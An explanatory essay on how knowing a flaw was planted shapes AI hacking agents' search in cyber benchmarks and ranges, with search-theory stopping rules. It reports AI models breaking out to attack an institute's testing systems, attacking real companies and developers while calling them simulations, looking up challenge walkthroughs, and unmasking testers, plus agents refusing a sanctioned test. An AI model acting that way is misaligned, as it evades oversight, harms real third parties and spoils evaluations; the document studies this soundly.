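# The existence guarantee in planted test environments and its effect on how AI agents search

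## Planted weaknesses and what their presence tells an agent

An AI hacking agent is a language model that searches a computer system for security flaws and tries to exploit them, with little or no human help. Companies run these agents against their own systems to find flaws before criminals do. Criminals run them too, and governments and AI developers test new models to learn how much damage they could do. In most of these tests, unlike in real systems, the designers have deliberately put a flaw into the target or chosen the target because it has a known one. Both kinds of flaw are called planted weaknesses here, and the target may be a network, a single machine, an application or a body of code.

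An agent can often tell that a test target contains a planted weakness, because its instructions may mention the flaw or the setting may give it away. The existence guarantee is the stated or inferable fact that the target contains at least one weakness the agent can exploit. A company that runs the same agent on its own payroll server can't offer this guarantee, because nobody knows whether the server has such a weakness. This difference could have a large effect on how long the agent keeps searching. Someone who knows their keys are in the house has more reason to keep looking after ten empty drawers than someone who may have left them on the train.

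### An agent on a test network

The language model in an agent only reads and writes text. Software around it, called the scaffold, supplies tools, memory and instructions. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark made from flaws that companies had paid outside researchers to report, used a simple scaffold. The model writes a shell command, the scaffold runs it on a Linux machine stocked with hacking tools and adds the output to the agent's memory, and the cycle repeats until the agent submits an answer or has called the model fifty times.

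That ceiling is the agent's budget. Other testers set it in dollars, hours or tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), and the choice affects the results. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) caps its shorter hacking tasks at 2.5 million tokens so that scores stay comparable over time. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), AISI acknowledges that this cap and its simple scaffold understate what the models can do.

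AISI uses cyber ranges for longer attacks. These are emulated networks of machines for practising or testing attacks. The security company SpecterOps helped design and build them, according to an acknowledgement from AISI in SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network. The agent starts with access to the network, and the designed attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance (finding out what machines and services are present) to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human about 20 hours.

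Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, was the first to finish The Last Ones. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* from April 2026. The next best model averaged 16. By May, AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10.

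AISI acknowledges that its ranges are easier than real networks because they have no active defenders or defensive tooling, and agents aren't penalised for actions that would set off alarms. It therefore declines to say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. These differences all concern defence. The existence guarantee is reflected only in AISI's conclusion that the model can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems", where the word "vulnerable" is accurate but easy to overlook.

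On a range, the guarantee also covers more than one flaw. If the designed path has 32 steps, an agent that gets stuck anywhere along it still has a next step to find, and an agent that knows it is on a range knows this. An intruder halfway into a real company has no such assurance and may already have got as far as anyone can.

### Four promises in one

A planted test usually comes with four guarantees: a weakness exists, the agent can reach it within the scope and budget, there is an intended route to it, and success will be recognisable. Each can fail while the others hold, so they are worth considering separately.

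Existence is the easiest to guarantee, because the designers can prove it by exploiting the flaw themselves. Zhang and colleagues wrote a working exploit for each of their 40 flaws and checked that it ran in the agent's environment. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built the *CyberGym* benchmark from 1,507 past flaws in 188 open-source projects. For each flaw, they already had an input that made the program crash, and they reran it before including the flaw.

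Guaranteeing that an agent can reach a flaw takes more than guaranteeing that the flaw exists. A real flaw may still be out of reach for an agent that isn't allowed to see the source code. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 15 web applications and eight multi-machine ranges, left out such flaws, including one that an attacker could trigger only by knowing the private names of classes in the code. Designers can check in this way whether a flaw is within scope, but they are closer to guessing when they judge whether an agent's budget is large enough. On The Last Ones, AISI saw agents still making progress as they approached the limit of 100 million tokens, so an agent with a budget of 10 million may run out of tokens before it reaches a solution that exists.

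An intended route means that somebody has planned how the attack should go. The AI security company Irregular organises the scenarios in its *CyScenarioBench* around attack trees, diagrams that set out the preconditions and dependencies of each step. An agent that assumes there is an intended route can reason about the designer as well as the machine, asking why an odd service is there or what it was supposed to do with a file, as human puzzle-solvers constantly do. This reasoning is a poor guide to a real network, which grew piece by piece with no overall designer. The intended route may not be the only one, though. Liu and colleagues saw agents find valid flaws that nobody had planted, including a previously unknown one in ComfyUI, a real and popular program.

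In capture-the-flag exercises, an agent knows it has succeeded when it obtains the flag, a secret string that it can get only by exploiting the target. Until then, it knows it has not finished. Ordinary security work gives no such assurance, because an auditor who finds nothing may have done the job properly. Zhang and colleagues point out that a flag shows testers that some exploit worked but not which flaw it used. Wang and colleagues instead use sanitizers, detectors that the compiler builds into a program to report memory errors when they happen.

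In practice the promises can fail separately, sometimes by accident. During the tests behind AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), a faulty prompt led agents in some runs to believe, wrongly, that the task had no solution within its scope. The weakness was still there, but the agents no longer believed they could reach it by permitted means. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes another case, in which a configuration error really had made the task impossible. The model kept going, and went as far as running code on an outside server to try to get into the institute's own testing systems. This does not show that the model still expected a legitimate solution, because it may have concluded that there was none and looked for the flag elsewhere.

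AISI is now adding checks that its tasks can be solved by the intended route. Anthropic, by contrast, has added to its pre-release tests a capture-the-flag task with no solution inside its scope, to see what its models do when the existence guarantee is false.

### Hints about the flaw

Benchmarks vary a great deal in how much an agent knows about where a flaw is and what kind it is, but hardly at all in whether the agent knows that a flaw exists.

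In CyberGym, the agent has to produce an input that triggers a flaw. Wang and colleagues run the input on the versions of the program from before and after the developers repaired the flaw. If only the unrepaired version crashes, the agent has reproduced the target flaw. A crash in the repaired version also counts as a success, since it reveals either a different flaw or an incomplete repair. Wang and colleagues define four levels of information for the task, from Level 0, the hardest, to Level 3.

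BountyBench makes a similar division by type of task. In Detect, the agent must find any of the known flaws in a given version of a system, and its exploit must work on that version and fail on at least one repaired copy. Taking down the server or damaging its data also counts. In Exploit, the agent works on one named flaw. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the difference with Lunary, a platform for AI developers on which any user could once delete another user's project. The Detect agent gets the code, a running server and logins for two users. The Exploit agent is told about the deletion flaw and gets the number of the project it must delete, along with a program that confirms the project is gone.

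| Setting | What the agent receives about the flaw | Does the target contain a known flaw? |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, Level 0 | Nothing beyond the code | Yes |
| CyberGym, Level 1 | A short description, typically of about 24 words, with details such as the flaw's type, cause and rough location | Yes |
| CyberGym, Level 2 | The description, plus a crash trace that lists functions, files and line numbers | Yes |
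| CyberGym, Level 3 | All of that, plus the repair and the repaired code | Yes |
| BountyBench, Detect | Nothing beyond the code, the running system and any logins | Yes |
| BountyBench, Exploit | Details of the flaw, a checking program and whatever else the exploit requires | Yes |
| AGENTCYBERRANGE web tasks, Level-0 | Nothing beyond the application's address | Yes |
| AGENTCYBERRANGE web tasks, Level-1 | The vulnerable pages | Yes |
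| AGENTCYBERRANGE web tasks, Level-2 | The vulnerable pages and the type of flaw on each | Yes |

Hints help agents a lot. With the models of early 2025, the best agent on BountyBench's Detect tasks succeeded on 12.5% of them, while the best on its Exploit tasks succeeded on 67.5%. In mid-2026 Liu and colleagues found that more concrete hints raised the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 16.1% to 33.0% on web applications, and from 31.7% to 46.3% on spreading an attack through an internal network. Hints can also narrow a search so that the agent misses other flaws. When Wang and colleagues removed the description, an agent running GPT-4.1 reproduced far fewer of the target flaws but found slightly more of the others, apparently because it explored more freely.

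None of these comparisons measures the effect of the existence guarantee, because the guarantee is the same in every row, as the right-hand column shows. Level 0 and Detect resemble a human researcher's work on unknown code in that the agent has no clue where to look, but the code is still in the benchmark because it has a flaw. Measuring the guarantee's effect would mean varying it while the hints stay fixed, which is roughly what some experiments on prompt wording do.

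Designers have a good reason to test agents on known flaws with known repairs, because they can score the results quickly and reliably. Open-ended discovery is very hard to score. Wang and colleagues note that researchers who study fuzzing, which automatically runs programs on large numbers of test inputs, recommend 30 runs of 24 hours each before drawing conclusions. Doing the same with AI agents, they add, could be prohibitively expensive.

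A hint can also change the unit to which the guarantee applies. An agent that knows only an application's address has a guarantee about the application as a whole. If it is given a list of vulnerable pages, it has a guarantee about each page listed and can ignore the rest. Liu and colleagues instead widen the unit by including services with no vulnerability in their ranges, so an agent can count on a way through the network but not on a way into any particular machine. Two other benchmarks, PACEbench and TermiBench, also mix vulnerable systems with systems that are not vulnerable. PACEbench calls the assumption this is meant to break the "presumption of guilt".

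### How the promise reaches the agent

Sometimes the testers state outright that a weakness exists, as Liu and colleagues do when they list the vulnerable pages. More often the request implies it. In the capture-the-flag evaluations that Anthropic reviewed after several of its models had broken into real systems, the agent received a fictional scenario, a target machine and a flag to retrieve from it. Asking for the flag presupposes that it exists and that the agent can get it, so the testers hardly need to add that the machine is vulnerable.

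A test target can suggest that a weakness was planted even when the prompt does not. David and Gervais (2026), in *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks*, compared ways of organising several agents on 20 small services with one planted flaw each. Their main prompt allows a null report, in which an agent concludes that it found no exploitable weakness and describes what it checked. The prompt even supplies the phrase "No major vulnerabilities identified", so its wording does not guarantee that a flaw exists. But the services have only 15 to 44 lines of code, and each exposes one endpoint, in one case an address ending in "admin/promote". An agent familiar with real software has good reason to suspect an exercise. David and Gervais did not study whether their models drew that inference.

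Their scaffold, like the targets, encouraged the agent to assume a flaw existed. In the single-agent version, the agent lists suspected flaws and tries to exploit them in order. The final report is the first success, or a placeholder marked as failed if nothing works. The agent gets no credit for finding nothing, even though the prompt allows it. This scoring is correct when all 20 targets are flawed, but it builds the existence guarantee into the scaffold.

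An agent may also recognise a planted target because it is well known. Security students practise on deliberately broken programs such as Damn Vulnerable Web Application, whose name is itself an existence guarantee, and solutions to old capture-the-flag challenges are widely available online. CAISI, the US government's counterpart to AISI, searched its past test records and found models looking up walkthroughs for the challenges they were supposed to be solving. Models that do this are treating the target as a puzzle somebody has already solved. Their searches are weaker evidence that models recognise a planted target unprompted, because the wording of such tests often makes the setting plain.

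Agents can also work out who is testing them. In April 2026 AISI reported that OpenClaw, an open-source agent running in a sealed-off environment at the institute, had identified the organisation by name despite countermeasures and had inferred a human operator's identity. An agent that knows it is at a testing institute could easily infer that the machine has a weakness, though the result does not show an agent doing so.

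The best evidence of how firmly models hold to the belief that they are in an exercise comes from the incidents that Anthropic reviewed. The testers had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. An internal research model ran checks and at first decided that it was on a replica of the entire internet. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but attacked it anyway, assuming that a company reachable from the exercise network and sharing the fictional target's name must be part of the task. Similarly, an agent in AISI's tests judged that GitHub, the code-sharing site, was "genuinely real", yet according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, it appears to have taken the developers on the site for part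 of the scenario.

These statements may not be a direct record of belief. When Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the environment was real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic attributes this to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence so as to justify continuing the task. Anthropic also showed the same tool outputs to separate copies of Mythos 5 without the task that had led up to them, and these copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. The hours spent inside a capture-the-flag exercise therefore seem to have changed how the model read the evidence.

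Instructions written for planted tests are also used where nothing has been planted. After their main experiments, Wang and colleagues took the Level 0 set-up, in which the agent receives a codebase and an instruction to trigger any vulnerability in it, and applied it to the current versions of 431 open-source projects. The agent could still recognise success, because a flaw would show up as a crash, but it no longer had any assurance that a flaw was there. It caused 16 crashes across 1,748 programs, which inspection reduced to 8 distinct vulnerabilities. The experiment does not show whether the programs that did not crash had flaws that the agent missed or had none.

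## What there is to find in real networks and code

An agent without an existence guarantee can still estimate its chances, which depend heavily on the size of the system it is searching. A large network almost always has a way in, but a single machine on that network usually has none that an agent could find in a day. Most code that looks suspicious is also harmless.

Suppose one machine in a thousand has an exploitable flaw and flaws occur independently. An agent assigned to one machine then has a 0.1% chance of having anything to find. For 250 machines the chance is about 22%, and for 8,000 it is over 99.9%. Real flaws tend to cluster, because an administrator who leaves the factory password on one device has often left it on all of them. Some networks will therefore have many flaws and others none, but a bigger network still has more places where a flaw could occur.

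### A live university network

The best evidence about a whole network comes from *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025). Ten cybersecurity professionals and several AI agents looked for flaws in a large research university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines, or hosts. Nobody had planted anything, and the researchers told the professionals that the environment was real and that no hosts had been added or removed. They also advised them to move on if they couldn't find severe flaws. The university had reasonable defences, including monthly vulnerability scans and deadlines for repairs. Each professional received $2,000 and a student-level account, and could do up to ten hours of active work over four days.

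All ten professionals found at least one critical flaw that gave them system or administrator-level access. Each had 3 to 13 valid findings, and together they found 49 distinct vulnerabilities. Most participants found the same two, but most of the others were found by only one or two people. With so little overlap, there are probably more flaws that none of them found. The researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, found one that all ten had missed. It was on an old Dell management server with outdated encryption that modern browsers reject. The professionals gave up when their browsers failed, while ARTEMIS connected from the command line with certificate checks switched off.

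Flaws were much rarer per host. If each of the 49 flaws were on a different machine, they would affect about 0.6% of the 8,000 hosts. The true share could well be higher, since some findings covered many machines and nobody could examine that many hosts closely in ten hours. Even so, someone who picked one host at random would have had little reason to expect a way in.

The test covered a single network whose owner had agreed to it, and organisations that invite testers aren't a random sample. The university's IT staff also knew about the test and approved actions they would normally have blocked. A real intruder might therefore have had a harder time, although the flaws were real.

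### What the agents reported and when they stopped

ARTEMIS has a supervisor model that sends sub-agents to investigate promising hosts, and a triage module that tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. Lin and colleagues ran it once with GPT-5 throughout and once with a mix of models as the supervisor and Claude Sonnet 4 as the sub-agents. They also ran OpenAI's coding agent Codex and CyAgent, a simpler scaffold with a single agent. Three other agents found nothing, because Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task and Incalmo stalled during reconnaissance.

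| Participant | Findings submitted | Share valid |
|---|---|---|
| Ten professionals combined | 71 | 97% |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 82% |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 55% |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 80% |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% |

Eight of the ten professionals submitted nothing invalid. One of the other two lost a point only for a duplicate, which counts as invalid here. The agents' errors were more substantial. In three of its four false findings, the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS wrongly considered web pages built with a tool called Streamlit to be exposed. ARTEMIS also reported a successful login with a default password because the server had replied "200 OK", but the server had rejected the login and sent ARTEMIS back to the login page. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the missing flag would have revealed the mistake.

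The mixed-model ARTEMIS nevertheless came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals, on a score that rises with both severity and technical difficulty. Its nine valid findings included several critical ones. Neither CyAgent run found a critical flaw, although every professional did.

The agents also differed in how long they searched. Codex signalled that it was finished in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in just under two hours, while the professionals kept submitting findings throughout their allotted time. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, of which Lin and colleagues counted the first ten. It kept going partly because its scaffold restarts the model after it decides to stop, so the longer run doesn't show that its models were more persistent. When the supervisor declares itself finished, either because it has found enough or because it decides there is nothing more to find, the scaffold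 summarises the work so far, clears the model's memory and starts a new session. In the mixed-model version, the scaffold also switches to a different supervisor.

Lin and colleagues didn't time the same agents on planted targets, so their results don't show whether the lack of an existence guarantee caused the early stops. On Cybench, a set of planted capture-the-flag tasks, GPT-5 solved 48.6% with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent, a gap they attribute to chance. On the university network, the same model scored 53.2 points with ARTEMIS and 19.4 with CyAgent, a difference that had barely appeared on the planted tasks. They attribute this difference to better planning and execution in a complex environment, and the restarts may have helped too.

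### Four known flaws and five levels of hints

ARTEMIS missed some flaws that the professionals had found. To test whether it could find them, Lin and colleagues had the GPT-5 version look for four of them, with five levels of hints and up to two hours per attempt. The hints ranged from detailed guidance to only the host's identity.

| Flaw | High | Medium | Low | Informational | Host only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
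| Mail server that lets anyone send signed email | Found | Found | Found | Missed | Missed |
| Database injection on a login page | Found | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Malicious script stored in a profile page | Found | Missed | Found | Missed | Missed |
| Remote console with no password | Missed | Found | Missed | Missed | Found |

The last row is uncertain, because Lin and colleagues' text says ARTEMIS found the remote console flaw at the medium and high levels. Either way, ARTEMIS found each of the four flaws at least once. Lin and colleagues conclude that it had more trouble recognising signs of a vulnerability than carrying out the attack.

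In its eight attempts with the two weakest levels of hint, ARTEMIS submitted 20 findings but found the intended flaw at most once. The other findings were minor or unexploitable. Lin and colleagues suspect that the agent moved on once it had found something else on the host. The same thing happened in the main test, where it reported minor configuration faults in the remote console but missed that anyone could use the console to control a Windows machine. An agent that expects to find a flaw may therefore settle for a trivial one.

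The trial can't show how much the guarantee itself matters. Each cell in the table is a single run, so luck could explain many of the differences. The hints also revealed both that a flaw existed and something about where it was, and even the weakest hint narrowed the search from 8,000 hosts to one. No run used a host without a known flaw. The models date from 2025, and current ones would probably need less help.

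### Whole codebases

Large codebases, like large networks, still contain flaws even after heavy testing. The Linux kernel has more than 30 million lines of code, and Google has fuzzed it continuously since 2016. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless reports around 200 distinct crashes found with the help of AI agents. More than 20 of the bugs have so far received CVE numbers, the public identifiers for vulnerabilities, and one of these had been in the kernel for over four years.

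That four-year-old bug also shows that an agent can't always exploit a flaw that exists. The kernel's protections stopped the attack at an early step, and the agent tried for two days to get around them and failed. A human expert then found a way to delay the step that triggered the protections and advised the agent on which technique to use. With this help, the agent completed the exploit. If the agent had worked alone, its user might have concluded that the bug was harmless.

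Smaller projects vary more. In *OpenAnt*, Korda and Evron (2026) ran an AI scanner on eight popular open-source projects and found at least one flaw in each that the scanner could reproduce in its own test. Two workflow automation tools, Flowise and n8n, accounted for 113 of the 144 reproduced flaws. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and Rails, a web framework, had one each. Korda and Evron deliberately chose projects with code that outsiders can reach, so their sample is weak evidence of how many projects in general are free of flaws.

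The CyberGym team's scan of 431 open-source projects had a very different result. It found eight distinct vulnerabilities, which can have affected at most eight projects, so at least 98% had no confirmed flaw. Different methods explain much of the gap. CyberGym's agent had to crash a program, which mostly reveals memory errors, whereas Korda and Evron's scanner looked for problems such as missing permission checks, which rarely cause crashes. A project could therefore pass one scan and still have many flaws that the other would find.

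Real software can also contain known flaws in third-party components. *AgOSS* (2026) scanned 55 repositories of agricultural software without AI and found such flaws in 36. But a program with a vulnerable component isn't necessarily exploitable, since it may never use the faulty part.

The largest AI scans don't show how many projects are free of vulnerabilities. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with Claude Mythos Preview by May. Its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) lists 5,087 suspected or confirmed vulnerabilities disclosed in 680 projects by November 2. Subtracting 680 from 1,000 doesn't give the number of clean projects, because Anthropic has probably scanned more projects since May and outside reviewers had examined only 6,376 of its 37,966 candidate flaws. The dashboard has no figure for projects where the models found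 nothing.

Other organisations publish even less about scans that find nothing. In August 2026 the Apache Software Foundation, which oversees many widely used open-source projects, scanned 230 of its repositories in three days with Claude Mythos 5. Its *Security scanning at Foundation scale* (2026) reports critical vulnerabilities and few false positives but gives no numbers for either, or for repositories without findings.

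Even complete figures would count only the flaws that a scan had found. Nobody knows how many vulnerabilities an AI system has missed in real software, so *SoK*, a review of AI vulnerability research (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), judges systems by the share of their reported results that prove correct.

### Functions and suspected flaws

The chance of finding a flaw is much lower in a single function, a short named block of code. Korda and Evron's eight projects contained 64,132 functions. Their scanner discarded those that outside input couldn't reach, which left 2,281. A model classified 586 of these as exposed to attack and flagged 376 as potentially vulnerable. The scanner then had a model play a remote attacker with no special access and try several ways of exploiting each function, which left 190. Finally, it generated a working test for 144 of them.

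About one function in 445 therefore had a reproduced flaw, even though every project had at least one. In OpenSSL it was one in 15,232. An agent that assumes a project has a flaw may be right, but it still has almost no evidence that the function it is reading is flawed. When flaws are this rare, even a fairly accurate detector can produce mostly false reports.

Reproducing a suspicious behaviour doesn't prove that it is a vulnerability either. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026) examined 67 repositories of software for AI agents. An automatic analysis marked 23,866 places in the code as candidates, across 65 of the repositories. The researchers reproduced 22 behaviours to form a reference set, of which only one was a confirmed vulnerability and another was awaiting further checks. The other 20 were real behaviours that an agent would have reported if it had stopped at reproduction, but existing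 protections or the way people used the software meant that they weren't vulnerabilities under the conditions tested.

Korda and Evron's 144 flaws have only passed this kind of test. A model wrote each exploit and set up the environment in which it ran, so a faulty assumption about how people deploy the software could affect both. Their figures are therefore best read as counts of the flaws the tool could demonstrate, which may be more than the projects' developers would accept.

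### What maintainers accept

The maintainers of an open-source project decide whether a reported flaw matters in practice. Some of the most detailed accounts come from Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a data transfer program installed on billions of devices. Before curl's first Mythos scan in May 2026, other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes, so most of the easier flaws were already gone.

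*Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes an AI model's scan of 178,000 lines of curl code, which produced five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl security team reduced these to one, of low severity. Of the other four, three were false positives describing limitations that curl's documentation already mentioned, and one was an ordinary bug. The model had noted in its report that curl was among the most thoroughly audited programs of its kind, and that finding anything in curl's core was unlikely. It found nothing there. Its assessment may have been correct, but it may also have searched less hard where it expected to find nothing.

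A later, larger scan gave a similar result. In November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers accepted five, all of low severity, and classified 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs at all. The remaining one was wrong, and its suggested repair would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. The project had recently raised its threshold for calling something a vulnerability, which lowered the number accepted.

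Much of the gap between the 11% acceptance rate and the 94.2% on Anthropic's dashboard comes from what each figure counts. The dashboard figure is the share of reviewed findings that outside security firms had confirmed. It includes real bugs that a maintainer may decline to fix, for example because they fall outside the project's threat model (its account of which attacks it is meant to resist). By a similarly broad standard, 41 of curl's 45 reports, or 91%, identified a real problem, though most of these problems were not vulnerabilities.

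A threat model can help an agent make this distinction. Before the Apache scans, 75 project committees wrote down which parts of their software mattered most, what it trusted by design and what was out of scope. The Apache Software Foundation found that scans with a reviewed threat model cost about a fifth less, because the agent spent less effort rediscovering the developers' deliberate choices.

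Severity ratings need checking too. By May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 reported flaws in open-source projects, all rated high or critical by Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic, 90.6% were valid, but only 62.4% were both valid and as serious as the model had estimated. Maintainers appear to be stricter. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared ratings for the published findings that both Claude and a maintainer had scored. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that high. Anthropic prioritizes serious findings for review and disclosure, so these percentages don't describe everything its models find, but they suggest that many real targets contain flaws less serious than agents report.

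Many vulnerabilities can remain after a scan that finds few. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, announced that curl's October release would fix 22 vulnerabilities, one serious enough for the project to bring the release forward. Some may have entered the code after the May scan, but by November the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities since the start of the year, compared with 188 published in its entire history before that scan.

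Researchers disagree about whether repeated searches eventually use up the supply of vulnerabilities. Lbath and colleagues cite earlier work that found no clear decline in mature software, and another study that found one in the OpenBSD operating system after years of audits. They found that the number of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026. Reports of severe bugs that had survived for a decade or more in widely used code became several times more common. Many of these programs had presumably looked clean to earlier searchers.

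## How failed attempts should change belief and when search should stop

An agent that has found nothing has to decide whether to keep looking. Search theory, a branch of applied mathematics, describes what an ideal searcher would do. It began in a US Navy research group that hunted submarines during the Second World War, as Hong (2026) recounts in *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability*, and the US Coast Guard's rescue planning software still relies on it. The same mathematics applies when an agent searches a program for a flaw.

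Much of the classic theory includes an existence guarantee. In the framework that Hong takes from a 1975 book by Stone, the searcher doesn't know where the target is, but the probabilities of its possible locations add up to 1, so it must be somewhere in the search area. Later researchers dropped this assumption, and their results show that it matters.

### Belief after a failed hour

Let p be the searcher's initial belief that a target has a flaw, and q the chance of finding the flaw in an hour if it exists. Suppose the searcher knows q, each hour is an independent attempt, and success is unmistakable. After n failed hours, the probability that the flaw exists is

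p(1−q)^n / [p(1−q)^n + 1 − p]

The numerator is the probability that the flaw exists and the searcher has missed it n times. The denominator is that probability plus the probability that there was never a flaw.

If p = 0.3 and q = 0.2, then 300 of 1,000 such targets have a flaw, and the searcher finds 60 of the flaws in the first hour. That leaves 940 targets without a find, of which 240, or 25.5%, are flawed. In the second hour the searcher finds another 48, leaving 892 targets, of which 192, or 21.5%, are flawed. The belief that a remaining target is flawed falls because each hour of search removes only flawed targets from the pool.

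With an existence guarantee, p is 1 and the pool contains no clean targets, so the formula gives a probability of 1 after any number of failures. If q = 0.2, twenty failed hours in a row would happen only about 1.2% of the time, but a searcher who is certain of both the flaw and q has to attribute them to bad luck and still expect a 0.2 chance of success in the next hour.

### When another hour is worth its cost

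Suppose an hour of searching costs $20 and a find is worth $1,000. The expected value of the next hour is the current belief times q times $1,000, and the searcher should continue while this exceeds $20.

| Failed hours | Belief that a flaw exists | Chance of a find in the next hour | Value of the next hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.060 | $60.00 |
| 1 | 0.255 | 0.051 | $51.06 |
| 2 | 0.215 | 0.043 | $43.05 |
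| 3 | 0.180 | 0.036 | $35.99 |
| 4 | 0.149 | 0.030 | $29.87 |
| 5 | 0.123 | 0.025 | $24.63 |
| 6 | 0.101 | 0.020 | $20.20 |
| 7 | 0.082 | 0.016 | $16.49 |

The search stops after seven hours because the seventh is only just worth its cost and an eighth would not be. The break-even belief is the hourly cost divided by the product of q and the value of a find, here 20 / (0.2 × 1,000) = 0.1. *Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu) derives the same threshold for people working on a project that may be impossible.

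This rule looks only one hour ahead, which could be a mistake if an unprofitable hour sometimes led to profitable ones. *Bayesian Sequential Search with Censored Observations* (Lehrer and Li, 2026) proves that looking one step ahead is enough when no observation can raise the value of a further step. For a single target, each failure lowers that value or leaves it unchanged. *ILA Stopping Rules for a Search with Uncertain Sensor Capability* (Tatsuno and Kisi, 1982) shows that this holds even when the searcher is unsure both whether the target exists and how strong the sensor is.

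A searcher who stops after seven hours misses 21% of the flaws that exist, and still believes there is an 8% chance that this target has one. *Adaptive Search and Stop with Uncertain Sensor Capability* (Kishi and Tatsuno, 1981) gives the probability that such a search succeeds as (p − y) / (1 − y), where p is the searcher's starting belief and y is the belief at which it gives up. Here that is about 24%. If an agent regularly starts at 30% and gives up at 8% but succeeds much less often than that, its beliefs must be wrong.

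The initial belief has a large effect on how long to search, but only complete certainty makes the search endless.

| Initial belief that a flaw exists | Hours before stopping |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 31 |
| 0.999 | 41 |
| 1 | Never stops |

An agent that allowed a 1% chance that a configuration error had made the test impossible would give up after 31 hours. Lowering that chance to 0.1% would add ten hours, and lowering it to zero would remove the limit. An agent should rarely be certain that a test is possible, since such errors do occur, as one did at AISI.

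At the other extreme, many real hosts aren't worth an hour of searching. With an initial belief of 0.6%, the rough estimate for Lin and colleagues' university network, the first hour on a randomly chosen host is worth $1.20.

Believing in a guarantee that doesn't hold is expensive. Suppose 30% of targets have a flaw, but an agent with a budget of 50 hours per target is certain that they all do. It finds nearly all the flaws but searches every clean target for the full 50 hours, and loses about $430 per target on average. An agent with the correct belief gives up after seven hours and gains about $115 per target. The opposite mistake costs less in this example. When every target has a flaw, an agent that initially puts the chance of one at 30% and gives up after seven hours still gains $711 on average, compared with $900 for one that never gives up.

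### Why a promised flaw can be worth abandoning

An agent that knows a flaw exists may still not know how hard it is to find. Suppose the flaw is equally likely to be easy to find, with a 0.4 chance of discovery per hour, or hard to find, with a 0.02 chance. The chance of finding it in the first hour is the average, 0.21.

An easy flaw would remain unfound after ten hours of searching 0.6% of the time, and a hard one 82% of the time. After ten failed hours, the probability that the flaw is easy has fallen from 50% to 0.7%, and the chance of finding it in the next hour is about 2.3%. The searcher is still certain that the flaw exists but now has good reason to think it is hard to find.

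Whether to abandon the search depends on how much an hour costs and how much the find is worth. If the find is worth $1,000, an hour spent on a flaw known to be hard is worth exactly $20. At $20 an hour, the next hour is always worth slightly more than it costs, because there is still a small chance the flaw is easy. At $25 an hour, the searcher should give up after nine failures. The same is true at $20 an hour if the find is worth $800.

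Even a cheap search eventually has to end if there is no limit to how hard the flaw could be to find. Tatsuno and Kisi's numerical examples use a gamma distribution, a smooth spread of possible discovery rates with no lower limit above zero. If the average rate is 0.2 finds per hour, with a standard deviation of about 0.14, and searching costs $20 an hour for a reward of $1,000 a find, their rule ends the search for a flaw guaranteed to exist after 90 hours, when 1% of such flaws would still be undiscovered. Richardson and Belkin (1972), in *Optimal Search with Uncertain Sweep Width*, had already shown that a searcher who wants the best net return needs a rule for ending an unsuccessful search when the sensor's strength is unknown. According to Tatsuno and Kisi, their theorem gives the same result when the object certainly exists.

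Without a guarantee that a flaw exists, each failed attempt is evidence both that there is no flaw and that any flaw is hard to find. Suppose there is a 70% chance of no flaw, a 15% chance of an easy one and a 15% chance of a hard one. If searching costs $20 an hour, the searcher should stop after three hours, because an easy flaw would probably have turned up by then. But the probability that a flaw exists has fallen only from 30% to 20%. After ten hours it is still 15%, and another hour of searching is worth about $3.

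Deciding to stop searching is therefore separate from concluding that the target is clean. An agent could be right to stop even if it would be wrong to report that the target is secure.

### Inference by elimination across hosts

If exactly one of ten hosts is weak and checks never miss a weakness, nine clean checks prove that the tenth host is the weak one. If each host instead has an independent 10% chance of being weak, the tenth host's chance is still 10% after nine clean checks. About 35% of such networks have no weak host.

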